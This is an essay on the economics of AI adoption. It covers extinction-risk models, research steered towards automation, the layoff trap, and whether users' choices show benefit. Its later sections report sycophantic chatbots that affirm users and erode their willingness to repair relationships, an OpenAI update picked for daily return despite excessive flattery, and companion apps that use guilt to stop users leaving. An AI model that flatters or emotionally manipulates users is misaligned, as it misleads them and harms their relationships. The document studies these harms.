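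In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) challenges another assumption, that society learns about the danger by waiting. Some harms may show up only when people use the technology. Economic Policy's summary of the argument, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, gives misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as examples. If harms show up only through use, society learns nothing about them by delaying adoption, and faster adoption can be better.

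Suppose, for illustration, that AI gives society a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but there is a 30 per cent chance that it also does damage of 4 in each. Full adoption in the first period loses 0.2 on average but reveals whether AI is harmful. If society can then stop, it continues only in the 70 per cent of cases where AI is safe, so it gains 0.7 on average in the second period and comes out 0.5 ahead overall. If it can't stop, it loses another 0.2 on average and would have done better not to start.

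Gans's reply is strong for harms that people can notice and undo, such as those from a bad tutoring product, but it does little to weaken the case for caution about irreversible disasters.

### Growth against extinction

The economist Charles Jones takes up the most extreme version of the problem, in which AI either makes everyone much richer or kills them. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which a journal published in 2024, asks how much risk of extinction a planner acting for everyone should accept. It is worth running the AI for another year as long as

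*yearly growth ÷ yearly risk of extinction > value of a year of life*

where the right-hand side is measured in years of average consumption. In the United States it is about 6, since economists value a year of life at around $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000.

Suppose AI brings 10 per cent growth and a 1 per cent yearly risk of extinction. The ratio of growth to risk is 10, so the planner should continue until people are rich enough to value a year of life at 10 years of consumption. When that happens depends on how much they gain from being richer.

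If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being (economists call this log utility), the value of life rises slowly. The planner should run the AI for 40 years, until people consume 55 times as much as today, and accept a 1 in 3 chance of extinction. If well-being instead has a ceiling, as in many standard economic models, the planner should stop after about four and a half years in Jones's middle case, with consumption up 57 per cent and a 4 per cent chance of extinction. At a yearly risk of 2 per cent, the growth rate is only five times the risk, and the planner should not start in either case.

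In a second version of the model, society takes the risk only once, when it adopts the AI. With the same ceiling on well-being, 10 per cent growth justifies a risk of up to 4.9 per cent. Even infinite consumption would justify only 7.1 per cent, because people who already have plenty gain little from having more. The acceptable risk with 10 per cent growth would rise much further, to 29 per cent, if AI also halved the death rate and so doubled life expectancy to 200 years.

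Profit and consumer surplus are imperfect measures of benefit because both are in dollars, and a dollar adds less to the well-being of someone who is already very rich. If Jones's ceiling is realistic, dollars overstate the benefit most in the futures where AI companies earn the most. For the same reason, revenue could greatly understate the value of a medical capability.

The limits of Jones's model could push its answer in either direction. The model treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of people, and anyone who thinks extinction is worse should accept less risk. It also leaves out spending on safety and the option of waiting until AI is safer. An extension of the model written for effective altruists, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, covers pauses, and in its corrected code of August 2025 a pause comes out better in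 some cases.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, finds that in most of the scenarios considered, it is worth spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year to reduce the risk, even if future generations are given no weight. An earlier draft compares this with Covid-19, when the United States in effect gave up about 4 per cent of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent.

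Unlike a company, Jones's planner acts for everyone. A company's owners and staff would also die in such a disaster, which gives them a reason for caution that the $500 billion example leaves out, but their share of the loss is small. US policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person. That comes to $500 million for a company of 5,000 people and $34 trillion for 340 million Americans.

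## The case that markets develop the wrong capabilities

Another objection to profit as a guide is that even if every AI product on sale did more good than harm, companies could still be putting their researchers and chips into the less beneficial ones.

Acemoglu (2023), in *Distorted Innovation*, gives an example from medicine. In the 2010s, Americans spent about $10 billion a year on antibiotics and more than $30 billion on dietary supplements, although there is little good evidence that supplements have any benefit. Supplements may still be worth selling, but an investor who followed the spending would have backed them over antibiotics.

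Economists have long supported subsidies for research in general, and many think the market should then decide what researchers work on. Acemoglu agrees that companies are better than officials at trying out new ideas. But he argues that unequal profit margins and harm to outsiders pull research in predictable directions, and that economists can measure both the margins and the harm.

### How a small bias grows

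In Acemoglu's model, a fixed number of scientists choose between two technologies that can partly replace each other, such as petrol engines and electric motors. Scientists move to the field where their improvements earn more, until both fields pay the same. Society would do better if they evened out the full benefit instead. If only technology 2 harms outsiders, the gap between the two outcomes is

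*best ratio ÷ market ratio = ((m₁ ÷ m₂) × (1 − h))ᵏ*

The ratio measures how advanced technology 2 is relative to technology 1. Sellers' profit is a share *m₁* of the price in the first field and *m₂* in the second. The harm that an improvement in technology 2 does to outsiders, as a share of the output it adds, is *h*. A result of 0.8 means that technology 2 should be 20 per cent less advanced, relative to technology 1, than the market makes it.

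The model accounts for appropriability through the profit shares, since scientists prefer the field where sellers keep more of the price. A tool whose users can pay very little attracts little research, however much good it would do.

The exponent *k* makes a small bias larger. It equals σ ÷ (1 − δσ), where σ measures how easily the economy can switch between the technologies and δ measures how much past discoveries in a field help with the next ones. Suppose *h* is 7 per cent, profit shares are equal and σ is 1.69, which is Acemoglu's estimate for automation. If past discoveries gave no help (δ = 0), the harmful technology would need to be 12 per cent less advanced than the market makes it. At his estimate for δ of 0.23, the figure is 18 per cent, and at 0.5 it would be 55 per cent. If δ were above about 0.59, research could not continue in both fields, and the economy would end up improving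 only one technology, which could easily be the worse one if it started far enough ahead.

Acemoglu estimated σ and δ from patents and medical articles. For automation, he used the fact that countries with ageing populations have fewer people for manual work and file more automation patents. His main estimates are:

| | What biases research | Best ratio ÷ market ratio | Loss from the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
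| Industrial automation, compared with other technology | Harm to workers of 7% | 0.79–0.82 | About 1% of consumption |
| Treating disease, compared with preventing it | Profit of 63% of the price for treatment and 32% for prevention | 0.43–0.45 | 5–6% of health care consumption |
| Fossil fuels, compared with clean energy | Climate damage to the US of 13% | 0.44–0.57 | 2–3% of consumption |

Automation harms workers when it replaces jobs that pay more than they could earn elsewhere. Suppose a job pays $100 a day, the worker's next best job would pay $85, and a machine can do the work for $90. The firm saves $10 by buying the machine, but the worker loses $15, so society is $5 worse off. Studies find that people who lose their jobs see their wages fall by 15 per cent on average, and Acemoglu combined this figure with estimates of how many jobs robots eliminate.

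These numbers are very rough, and Acemoglu asks readers to treat all his results with "ample caution". With other methods and data, the automation ratio ranges from 0.34 to 0.91. Counting climate damage to the whole world raises *h* to 94 per cent and implies that research on fossil fuels should almost stop. In health care, Acemoglu also replaced the difference in profit with the difference in healthy years of life gained per dollar, drawn from 71 technologies. The ratio was then about 0.6, which is a smaller bias, but a loss of 17 to 18 per cent.

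The automation data also end in 2015 and mostly concern factories. They support the claim that markets can misdirect research, but they can't show how badly markets misdirect AI research today. Even where the bias is clear, the loss may be modest. An 18 per cent error in the direction of automation reduces consumption by only about 1 per cent, because the technology the market favours is still useful.

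### Replacing workers or assisting them

Acemoglu and the economist Pascual Restrepo had already applied this idea to AI in 2020, in *The Wrong Kind of AI?* They worried about "so-so" automation, which replaces workers without raising productivity much. The usual example is the self-checkout till. The shop needs fewer cashiers, but customers do the scanning, and the shop saves too little to cut prices or hire people for other work.

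Brynjolfsson (2022) made the best-known version of the argument in *The Turing Trap*. The title refers to Alan Turing's 1950 test of whether a machine could imitate a person well enough to be mistaken for one. Brynjolfsson thinks this goal has drawn too much research into copying what people already do. He distinguishes automation, in which a machine takes over a person's work, from augmentation, in which it helps people do things they couldn't do before.

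To show the limits of automation, Brynjolfsson imagines that the ancient Greeks had automated all their work. They would have had endless leisure and almost free clay pots, but no modern medicine. Most of the economic value created since then came from new goods and services, and 60 per cent of people now work in occupations that didn't exist in 1940.

Brynjolfsson gives several reasons why people choose automation anyway. Researchers find existing human skills convenient targets because they know the tasks are possible. Managers usually spend the most on labour, and they find it easier to swap a machine into one task and measure the saving than to redesign a business. Neither group bears the full harm when people lose work, which Brynjolfsson thinks includes addiction and crime in those people's communities. Workers whose knowledge has moved into machines also lose the bargaining power to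 insist on a share of the gains.

Brynjolfsson's history is better evidence about the total value of new products than about where the next AI researcher should work. Augmentation could have created most of the value so far and still be the harder field to make progress in now. The distinction between augmentation and automation is also less clear in practice than in theory. If an assistant helps customer service staff resolve 15 per cent more problems an hour, 13 per cent fewer staff can resolve the same number of problems. Whether anyone loses their job depends on whether demand for customer service grows.

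Gans's *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?* rejects the idea that AI is so-so. It responds to *Power and Progress*, in which Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argued that AI would replace skilled people without doing their work much better. Gans argues that firms adopt AI only where the gain is large, because adopting it is difficult and disruptive. He cites programmers whose productivity had risen by as much as 50 per cent, and hospitals, which kept hiring radiologists despite predictions that AI would replace them.

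AI has improved enormously since that exchange in 2023, which strengthens Gans's case on productivity. But a large gain in productivity doesn't guarantee that the most profitable use of AI is also the most valuable to society. A firm might have a choice between saving $70 by replacing a worker and creating $100 of value by assisting one. If customers got most of the $100, the firm would still choose to replace the worker.

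### The layoff trap

A more recent argument applies even when automation is highly productive. Workers are also customers, so a firm that lays people off reduces spending on its own and its rivals' products. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models this situation, with each firm keeping all the savings from automating a job but bearing only a share of the lost demand.

Suppose an industry has 20 equal firms, each with 1,000 workers who earn $100 a day. AI can do each job for $30 a day, so automating a job saves the firm $70. A worker who loses a job recovers 30 per cent of the lost income through new work or benefits, and would have spent half of the remaining $70 on the industry's products. Each automated job therefore costs the industry $35 a day in sales. The firm that automates the job loses only $1.75 of this, and its 19 rivals lose the other $33.25.

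Some jobs are harder to automate than others. Suppose that fitting AI into the first job costs almost nothing, and that the cost for each additional job rises by $1 a day with every further 1 per cent of the firm's jobs automated. A firm maximizing its own profit keeps automating until this cost reaches $70 − $1.75, or $68.25. If the firms could decide together, they would stop at $70 − $35, or $35.

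| Per firm, per day | No automation | Best for the firms together | What each firm chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of jobs automated | 0% | 35% | 68.25% |
| Spending on AI | $0 | $10,500 | $20,475 |
| Change in profit | $0 | +$6,125 | +$597 |
| Income of the original workers | $100,000 | $75,500 | $52,225 |

The firms automate almost twice as many jobs as they would if they acted together, and lose about 90 per cent of the profit they could have gained. Every firm can foresee this, but a firm that cut back to 35 per cent while its rivals carried on would lose another $5,528 a day. The AI developer's revenue nearly doubles as its customers' gain almost disappears, so in this example its sales are a bad guide even to how much its own customers benefit.

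Competition makes the problem worse. A monopolist would bear the whole $35 and stop at the level that is best for the industry, while a firm with thousands of rivals would ignore almost all of it.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compare six policies and find that only a tax on each automated job fully corrects the problem. With 20 firms, the right tax is $33.25, the amount that each automated job costs rivals. A firm would then choose to stop automating at 35 per cent. It would be better off than without the tax only if the government returned enough of the revenue, regardless of how much the firm had automated.

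The other policies fail because they don't change the choice about the next job, or don't change it enough:

- A tax on profits takes the same share of profit whatever the firm does, so the most profitable level of automation stays the same.
- A universal basic income raises spending by a fixed amount, whether or not the firm automates another job.
- Giving workers a share of profits returns some of the lost spending to the industry. But even if workers received all the profits, the firms in this example would still automate 67 per cent of jobs.
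- Agreements between firms break down because each firm gains by cheating and can't easily see what its rivals are doing.
- Retraining helps by getting people back into work, but it removes the problem only if they recover all their lost income.

If displaced workers found better-paid jobs than the ones they lost, automation would increase spending and firms would automate too little. The case for the tax therefore depends on how quickly displaced workers find new jobs and how well those jobs pay. Earlier studies of layoffs found large and lasting income losses.

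The model covers one industry of identical firms that each make a single decision. In its basic version, wages are fixed and owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax several of these assumptions and find that the problem usually shrinks but remains. The exceptions are extreme cases, such as wages falling almost to the cost of AI.

The strongest objection is that total spending recovers, although in different industries. Owners save most of their extra earnings, which pushes interest rates down and encourages other people to borrow and invest. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that this would remove the case for the tax in an economy without frictions, but they reply that the objection fails when interest rates are already close to zero or when people who have lost their jobs can't borrow.

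The model's measure of the loss is also incomplete. In the basic version, the industry makes the same quantity of goods however much it automates, so weaker demand only lowers the price. As with the electricity bills, a price change moves money from one group to another, so some of the firms' lost revenue is a gain to people who can still afford to buy. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas leave out this gain because they add up wages and profits in dollars, although they acknowledge the problem in a version where AI also raises output. The clearer loss to society is the work that displaced people could have done but don't.

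There is little sign of the trap so far. US employers announced more than a million job cuts in 2025 and cited AI in roughly 55,000 of them. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say the distinctive evidence would be falling profits alongside mass layoffs, on a scale that has not yet appeared.

### Whether cheaper goods make up for lost jobs

AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) argues that lower prices can outweigh lost jobs. In the eighteenth century, 80 to 90 per cent of American workers were in agriculture. Today less than 2 per cent are, and real income per worker is about 25 times higher. Machines made food cheap, and people spent the money they saved on other things.

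Much of that money goes to work that machines still do badly. Corn costs about 10 cents a pound at the farm, but a pound of corn chips costs about $4, because people still have to drive the trucks and stock the shelves. If AI made programming almost free, spending would move towards work like nursing or construction, and wages in those jobs could rise.

This argument depends on AI being much better than the people it replaces. AI Frontiers accepts that a machine only slightly cheaper than a worker would eliminate the job and barely lower the price, which is Acemoglu and Restrepo's worry about so-so automation. It also accepts that people may not be able to move to new work fast enough. In 1830, English farm labourers rioted and smashed the threshing machines that had taken their winter work, though there was little or no rioting in areas with more alternative jobs. If AI could do every job,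 the owners of the machines would receive almost all the income.

Better AI therefore weakens one argument against automation and strengthens another. It makes so-so automation less likely, because larger savings leave more room for lower prices. But in the layoff trap, AI that produces more per job gives each firm another reason to automate, because the firm hopes to take sales from its rivals. When all of them automate, none gains market share. Buyers still benefit from cheaper goods in both cases, so whether the gains outweigh the losses depends mostly on how long displaced workers go without comparable work.

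### Whether anyone can choose a better direction

Even if the market chooses badly, governments might choose worse. The Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a US policy organisation, argues this in *AI: To Steer or Not To Steer*. Its first example is the laser, which its inventor described in 1964 as "a solution seeking a problem". Nobody then could have listed the laser's later uses in surgery, barcode scanners and telecommunications.

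An official who wanted to discourage so-so AI would have to predict whether a tool will assist workers or replace them, how much it will raise productivity, and which later inventions will depend on it. Even the first is hard to predict, because a marketing worker might use the same program to fix typos in a brochure or to produce the whole brochure. EIG also expects the largest AI companies to influence any rules, because they know more than the regulators, and to make it harder for smaller rivals to compete.

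The history of the telephone supports part of EIG's case. When AT&T introduced mechanical switches, many women who worked as operators lost their jobs, and those who found new ones tended to earn less. But young women who later entered the labour market found other work, and the switches led to modern telecommunications. EIG concludes that governments should help displaced workers and not interfere with the technology.

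Acemoglu's proposal is less ambitious than the one EIG attacks. A government can measure the harm from a technology and adjust incentives accordingly without knowing which inventions will succeed. This works fairly well for carbon emissions but is much harder for automation, as the range from 0.34 to 0.91 shows. A tax on automated jobs would also need a workable definition of an automated job. EIG's objection is therefore stronger against steering AI towards assisting workers than against steering energy research away from fossil fuels.

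A more radical objection is that nobody can steer technology at all. Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, argues that societies facing similar problems develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order. It cites the Aztecs, who had independently developed irrigation, street grids and currency before the Spanish reached Mexico. Mechanize accepts that governments have restricted nuclear power, but says they could do so only because coal and gas were available as substitutes. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and countries built them despite efforts to stop them. In its view, AI that replaces workers is like nuclear weapons, and the only choice is whether to build it sooner or later.

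Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, replies that similar societies often make different choices. People in ancient Mexico put wheels on toys but never used wheels for transport. Governments subsidised renewable energy for years before it could compete with fossil fuels. Modern AI also owes a lot to choices that didn't maximise profit, such as Google's decision to publish its research on the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Drago adds that Mechanize needs recruits, and that a company certain of the outcome wouldn't need to persuade anyone to help. Like Mechanize, Drago has a commercial interest in the answer, as a co-founder of the AI company Workshop Labs.

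Inventors respond to incentives. When the American Civil War cut off Southern cotton, British inventors patented many more machines for spinning Indian cotton, with no similar increase in weaving patents. After Germany reduced job protection in the Hartz reforms, firms there produced fewer automation inventions. Gans agrees with Acemoglu and Johnson that the direction of technology is a choice, and finds it persuasive that countries where workers have more power automate differently and still have competitive firms.

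Mechanize could still be right about where technology ends up. If so, societies could change only the order and speed of development, but that would matter a great deal to people working in the meantime. Drago thinks the order may also affect the outcome. Ordinary people are a large market for tools that help them compete with machines, but only while they have incomes to spend. If automation comes first, that market could shrink before the tools are any good.

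### What call centre jobs can show

Call centres are a natural place to look for these effects because AI can already answer many of the calls. The number of customer service representatives in the United States fell about 4 per cent, from 2,859,000 in 2023 to 2,753,000, according to the trade magazine Contact Center Pipeline (2026). The decline began in 2024, as AI was becoming more widespread.

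In the Philippines, by contrast, contact centres and related business services added about 60,000 workers in 2025, bringing the total to 1.68 million, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). The figures come from the industry, which has an interest in looking healthy. Its trade association says AI is helping to create new kinds of jobs (Quiambao, 2026, *PH contact center sector grows to 1.68 million workers despite AI expansion*). But Ammachchi (2026), in *The Philippine Paradox*, finds that employment in Philippine outsourcing is growing more slowly even as export revenue rises.

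These figures are compatible. Companies could be replacing some American staff with AI while moving other jobs to countries where labor is cheaper, which would lower the US total and raise the Philippine one. Moving jobs abroad could also produce both changes even if AI had no effect. As The Straits Times points out, Philippine employment might also have grown faster without AI. Industry totals can't show which explanation is right. A better test would compare similar firms that adopted AI at different times and measure reduced hiring as well as layoffs.

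Even a clear effect on jobs would not show whether AI in call centres was good for society. That also depends on whether callers get better help and lower prices, and on what happens to the staff. If those who lose their jobs end up in worse-paid work, their drop in pay is the kind of loss that Acemoglu's estimate includes and employers ignore.

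## Whether people's choices show what is good for them

The optimists' best evidence comes from the choices of people who use AI, though workers who lose their jobs to it did not choose it. For example, the Stanford estimate that AI gives US users $172 billion a year in consumer surplus treats someone who would want $100 to give up AI for a month as $100 better off for having it.

People's choices may not show what is good for them, for two reasons. Some products are worth having only because everyone else has them, and researchers have found good evidence of this in social media. People may also like things that harm them later, and the best evidence of this in AI comes from chatbots that flatter their users.

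### Leaving TikTok alone or together

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked more than 1,000 US college students what four weeks of TikTok or Instagram were worth to them. They began with the usual question of how much a student would need to be paid to deactivate an account while everyone else kept using theirs. Then they asked how much the student would want if all the other participating students at the university had also been offered money to deactivate. Finally, they asked how much the student would need to be paid, or would pay, to have every participating student's account deactivated at once, including their own.

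Real money depended on the answers. The researchers drew an offer at random, and a student received it only if their earlier answers showed they would accept it. Someone who would leave TikTok for $30 but asked for $60 could miss an offer of $45, so students had a reason to answer honestly. According to the paper's last draft, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) told students that the campus-wide deactivation would go ahead if two-thirds of students at their university signed up.

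| Average value of four weeks' access | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| User leaves alone | $55 | $47 |
| User leaves after other participants have been asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| All participants leave together, as users value it | −$24 | −$6 |
| All participants leave together, with non-users' answers included | −$43 | −$9 |
| Share of users who would pay for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |

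The average TikTok user wanted $55 to leave alone but would have paid $24 for everyone to leave. Both answers make sense because they compare using TikTok with different alternatives. The relationship is

*value of using it = value of its existence − value of being left out*

If life on a campus without TikTok is valued at $0, life on a campus where everyone has it is worth −$24 to the average user. The two answers imply that quitting alone would lower this to −$79. Using TikTok is therefore $55 better than quitting alone, but $24 worse than nobody having it. Ordinary estimates of consumer surplus measure only the $55 difference.

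This matters for profit because a company can gain customers by making life worse for people who don't use its product. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of iPhones, which show messages from Android phones in green bubbles. The colour may help sell iPhones by embarrassing people who don't own one, without making the phone any better.

*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief by the same researchers, reports that 83 per cent of students who didn't use TikTok would have paid something to remove it from campus. The researchers also asked users who wished a platform didn't exist why they still used it. The most common answer was fear of missing out, which 40 per cent gave for TikTok and 76 per cent for Instagram.

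The students might have answered carelessly because they doubted that the campus-wide deactivation would ever happen. In the Instagram survey, they gave it about a 45 per cent chance on average, and those who thought it more likely put a lower value on the platform. The researchers also ran the experiment on map apps, where there is little to miss out on. Students valued maps less when everyone had to give them up, but they still wanted a substantial payment to do so. So the method doesn't produce negative values by itself, although part of the drop for TikTok may have another cause, such as a dislike of seeing other people on their phones.

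A bigger problem is that people who wish they used social media less may have been keener to join the deactivation study. Only 57 per cent of the students who began the TikTok survey agreed to take part, and 46 per cent of those who began the Instagram survey. Also, when asked in a plain survey question, only 33 per cent of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without it, although 60 per cent had been willing to pay for everyone to leave for four weeks.

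For Instagram, the average was close to zero and most users would not have paid, so the experiment doesn't prove that social media does more harm than good everywhere. But it shows that people can willingly use a product they value at $55 and still be worse off because of it, by their own estimate.

### Whether AI is a trap too

Nobody appears to have published this test for AI chatbots. One reason to expect a different result is that a chatbot works just as well when none of your friends has one. But AI can also give its users an advantage over other people, and then each new user increases the disadvantage of going without it.

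The closest evidence is about homework. In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) asked 993 US parents of teenagers how much they would pay for their child to have a three-month premium subscription to a leading AI model, worth $60. Each parent answered for four cases, in which 20, 40, 60 or 80 per cent of other teenagers in their state used AI. Parents offered $1.83 more for every additional 10 percentage points, so their offers rose by about $11, or more than 60 per cent, from the lowest case to the highest.

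The researchers told roughly half of the parents about a trial in which high school students with unrestricted access to AI later did nearly 20 per cent worse on a test without it. These parents became much more pessimistic about what AI does to children's skills, yet they offered as much for the subscription as the others did. However, 57 per cent of them would have preferred that no student could use AI, compared with 44 per cent of the other parents.

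Follow-up experiments count against the explanation that parents offered more simply because they took other families' use as a sign that AI works. When the researchers told parents that more teenagers used AI, the parents did not rate AI significantly higher or become less keen on a ban. Some parents who wanted a ban but let their child use AI said they didn't want the child to fall behind.

This looks much like the TikTok result, but respondents had no money at stake when asked about a ban, and it is easy to say you would prefer a world without something. Schoolwork is also unusually competitive, since university places depend on how a child compares with others. Someone who asks a chatbot how to fix a boiler does no harm to a neighbour who doesn't. AI is probably a trap in some uses and an ordinary useful product in others.

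*Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026) describes another way sensible individual choices could leave everyone worse off. Model collapse is the decline in a model's quality when developers train it on the output of earlier models. In the paper's theory, people work in pairs on something like a report. Each person can do their half by hand, leave it to AI or do nothing.

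In one numerical example, doing half of a report by hand takes 2 units of effort and is worth 2.25 to each partner. Before AI exists, each partner gets 4.5 in value from the two halves for 2 in effort, a net gain of 2.5. AI cuts the effort to 1.5, and at first its work is just as good, so people start to switch. But its quality falls as more people use it. Once half of them do, a half done with AI is worth only 1.75 to each partner.

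At that point, a person who uses AI saves 0.5 in effort and loses 0.5 in value, so nobody gains by switching to or from AI. The partner also loses 0.5 but saves nothing. Everyone's average net gain is 2.25, less than before AI.

Baumann and colleagues prove that this always happens when people would have done the work without AI and quality falls steeply enough that some of them still do it by hand. For tasks nobody would otherwise do, such as transcribing meetings, AI makes people better off.

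The conclusion depends heavily on how severe the collapse is. If the whole report lost only 0.4 of its value when everyone used AI, everyone would switch and come out 0.1 ahead. The theory also assumes that AI's work is never better than a person's, which is no longer true for many tasks. And models have kept improving while AI-written text has spread across the internet. Model collapse could therefore cause a trap, but there is little sign of it so far.

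### Two weeks without AI

People can also misjudge what a product does to them even when other people's use of it makes no difference. Researchers can test this by taking the product away. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 US ChatGPT users and blocked their access to more than thirty AI assistants. A randomly chosen group went without AI for two weeks, and the rest for only one day.

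Most participants had used AI mainly to get things done, and very few of their conversations were about relationships. Even so, those who gave it up for two weeks became less lonely than the others, by about a tenth of a standard deviation, and were still less lonely two weeks after the trial. They also saw more people in person. Some said they asked friends or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked ChatGPT.

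The effect is small, though. Their mood and general psychological well-being did not change significantly, and about 42 per cent of those who described their social lives reported little or no change. They worked about as many hours as before, but hours don't measure how much they got done, so we can't tell from the trial whether the drop in loneliness outweighed the lost help.

Every participant had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, so the trial left out people who value it more than that. Each also gave it up alone. If their friends had stopped too, more people might have been free to talk, or more might have struggled with work that AI used to do.

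Still, the result suggests a loss that users may not notice. Someone who asks ChatGPT instead of a colleague saves a few minutes but misses a short conversation, and probably doesn't count that against the AI. If so, the payment that person would want for giving up AI overstates how much it helps.

### Flattery

Sycophancy is a clearer example of something that users like and that may be bad for them. The main evidence comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026). The researchers first tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and found that on average the models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. They also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where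 the forum had blamed the poster, and the models took the poster's side in 51 per cent of cases.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, people imagined being the person Reddit users had blamed for a dispute, and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a critical AI.

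| Effect of flattery, compared with criticism | Imagined disputes | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | 43–62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 21–28% lower | 10% lower |

People also rated the flattering replies 9 to 15 per cent higher for quality, and their stated likelihood of returning for similar advice was about 13 per cent higher. A company that judged its models by ratings and return visits would therefore count flattery as an improvement. Some of the harm would fall on the friend or partner who never got an apology, so the problem is an externality as well as a mistake by the user.

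Two features of the experiments make the harm hard to measure. In the real conflicts, nobody established who had been at fault, so some people who refused to apologise may have been right. The researchers also had no neutral AI to compare with, because people tended to read neutral replies as support. Part of the difference could therefore come from the critical AI making people more apologetic than they would have been on their own.

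A follow-up in May 2026 included a neutral AI. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people. The longest split 1,364 people between a flattering AI, a neutral one, a challenging one and no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations with it about personal problems over three weeks.

People who talked to the flattering AI ended up less satisfied with their social lives than people who talked to the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent as much time with others as before, and were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the AI as to friends and family. The flattering AI did not make them significantly less open to being wrong, and the groups did not differ in general mood.

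In a further test with 1,099 people, participants blamed the other person in a conflict no more after one conversation with the flattering AI than after one with the neutral AI. The test measured blame, not willingness to apologise, but the result makes it more likely that criticism produced some of the effect that Cheng and colleagues found.

Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 people try all three styles without labels and choose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6 per cent chose the flattering AI. They were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

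This choice may be reasonable. People felt better after talking to the flattering AI, and someone who has had a bad day may want comfort more than good advice. That comfort could be worth a fall of a fifth of a point in social satisfaction. But people chose after a few minutes of conversation, and the fall appeared over three weeks, so they could hardly have taken it into account.

### The update called HH

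In April 2025, OpenAI faced the same conflict between what users liked and what was good for them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reconstructed the events for the New York Times in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, using interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Its engineers made many versions and kept the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. They then ran an A/B test, giving different versions to different groups of users and comparing the results. Users preferred the answers from one version, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back every day when they had it.

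The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone also tried HH and thought its replies did too much to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI released it anyway, on Friday 25 April. Users quickly complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses, and when one of them asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw the update. Its staff later concluded that they had given too much weight in training to conversations users had liked.

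HH is good evidence about how well daily return ranks versions of a product. OpenAI was choosing among several versions that had all passed its tests, and HH did best on daily return, but the company soon judged it too flattering to keep. One case can't show how often this happens, but it does show that a company can pick a worse product by following its usual measure of success.

Users rejected HH within two days, which optimists can cite as evidence that the market worked. It did correct the most extreme version, but the people who complained were OpenAI's most vocal users, and the wider group in the A/B test had preferred HH. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from March that its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted had also been too sycophantic. GG remained the default for hundreds of millions of people. Complaints seem to have worked against flattery obvious enough to mock, but much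 less well against milder flattery.

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which flattered users less and handled signs of mental illness better. Some users found it cold and said they felt as if they had lost a friend. In October, Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told staff that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a target of 5 per cent more daily active users by the end of the year.

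That target could be harmless. OpenAI's spokesperson told the newspaper that people return to ChatGPT when they find it useful, and this must often be true. But flattering answers can also bring people back, and a count of daily users doesn't show which kind of answer did.

### Heavy users and AI companions

OpenAI had some evidence that heavy use could be a warning sign. In late 2024 its researchers and a team at MIT recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for a month, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries report. The researchers wondered whether a more human voice would make people too attached, but the voice made no difference. On average, the people who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes.

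Lonely people may use ChatGPT more, so the study doesn't show that heavy use caused the harm. The result is still a problem for treating use as a measure of benefit, because the users who look most satisfied in the company's figures were, on average, doing worst.

The same problem is sharper with AI companions, chatbots that companies sell as friends or romantic partners. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (Julian De Freitas and colleagues, 2025) examines how popular companion apps reply when a user says goodbye. In roughly two out of five cases, the app used an emotional tactic to delay the user, such as making them feel guilty for leaving or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments, people who received such replies wrote up to 14 times as much after saying goodbye. They stayed mostly out of curiosity or annoyance, and enjoyment did not explain the effect.

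Those extra messages are almost no evidence that people benefited, although a few more minutes of conversation is only a small harm. The tactics may not be profitable for long, since they also made people more inclined to stop using the app.

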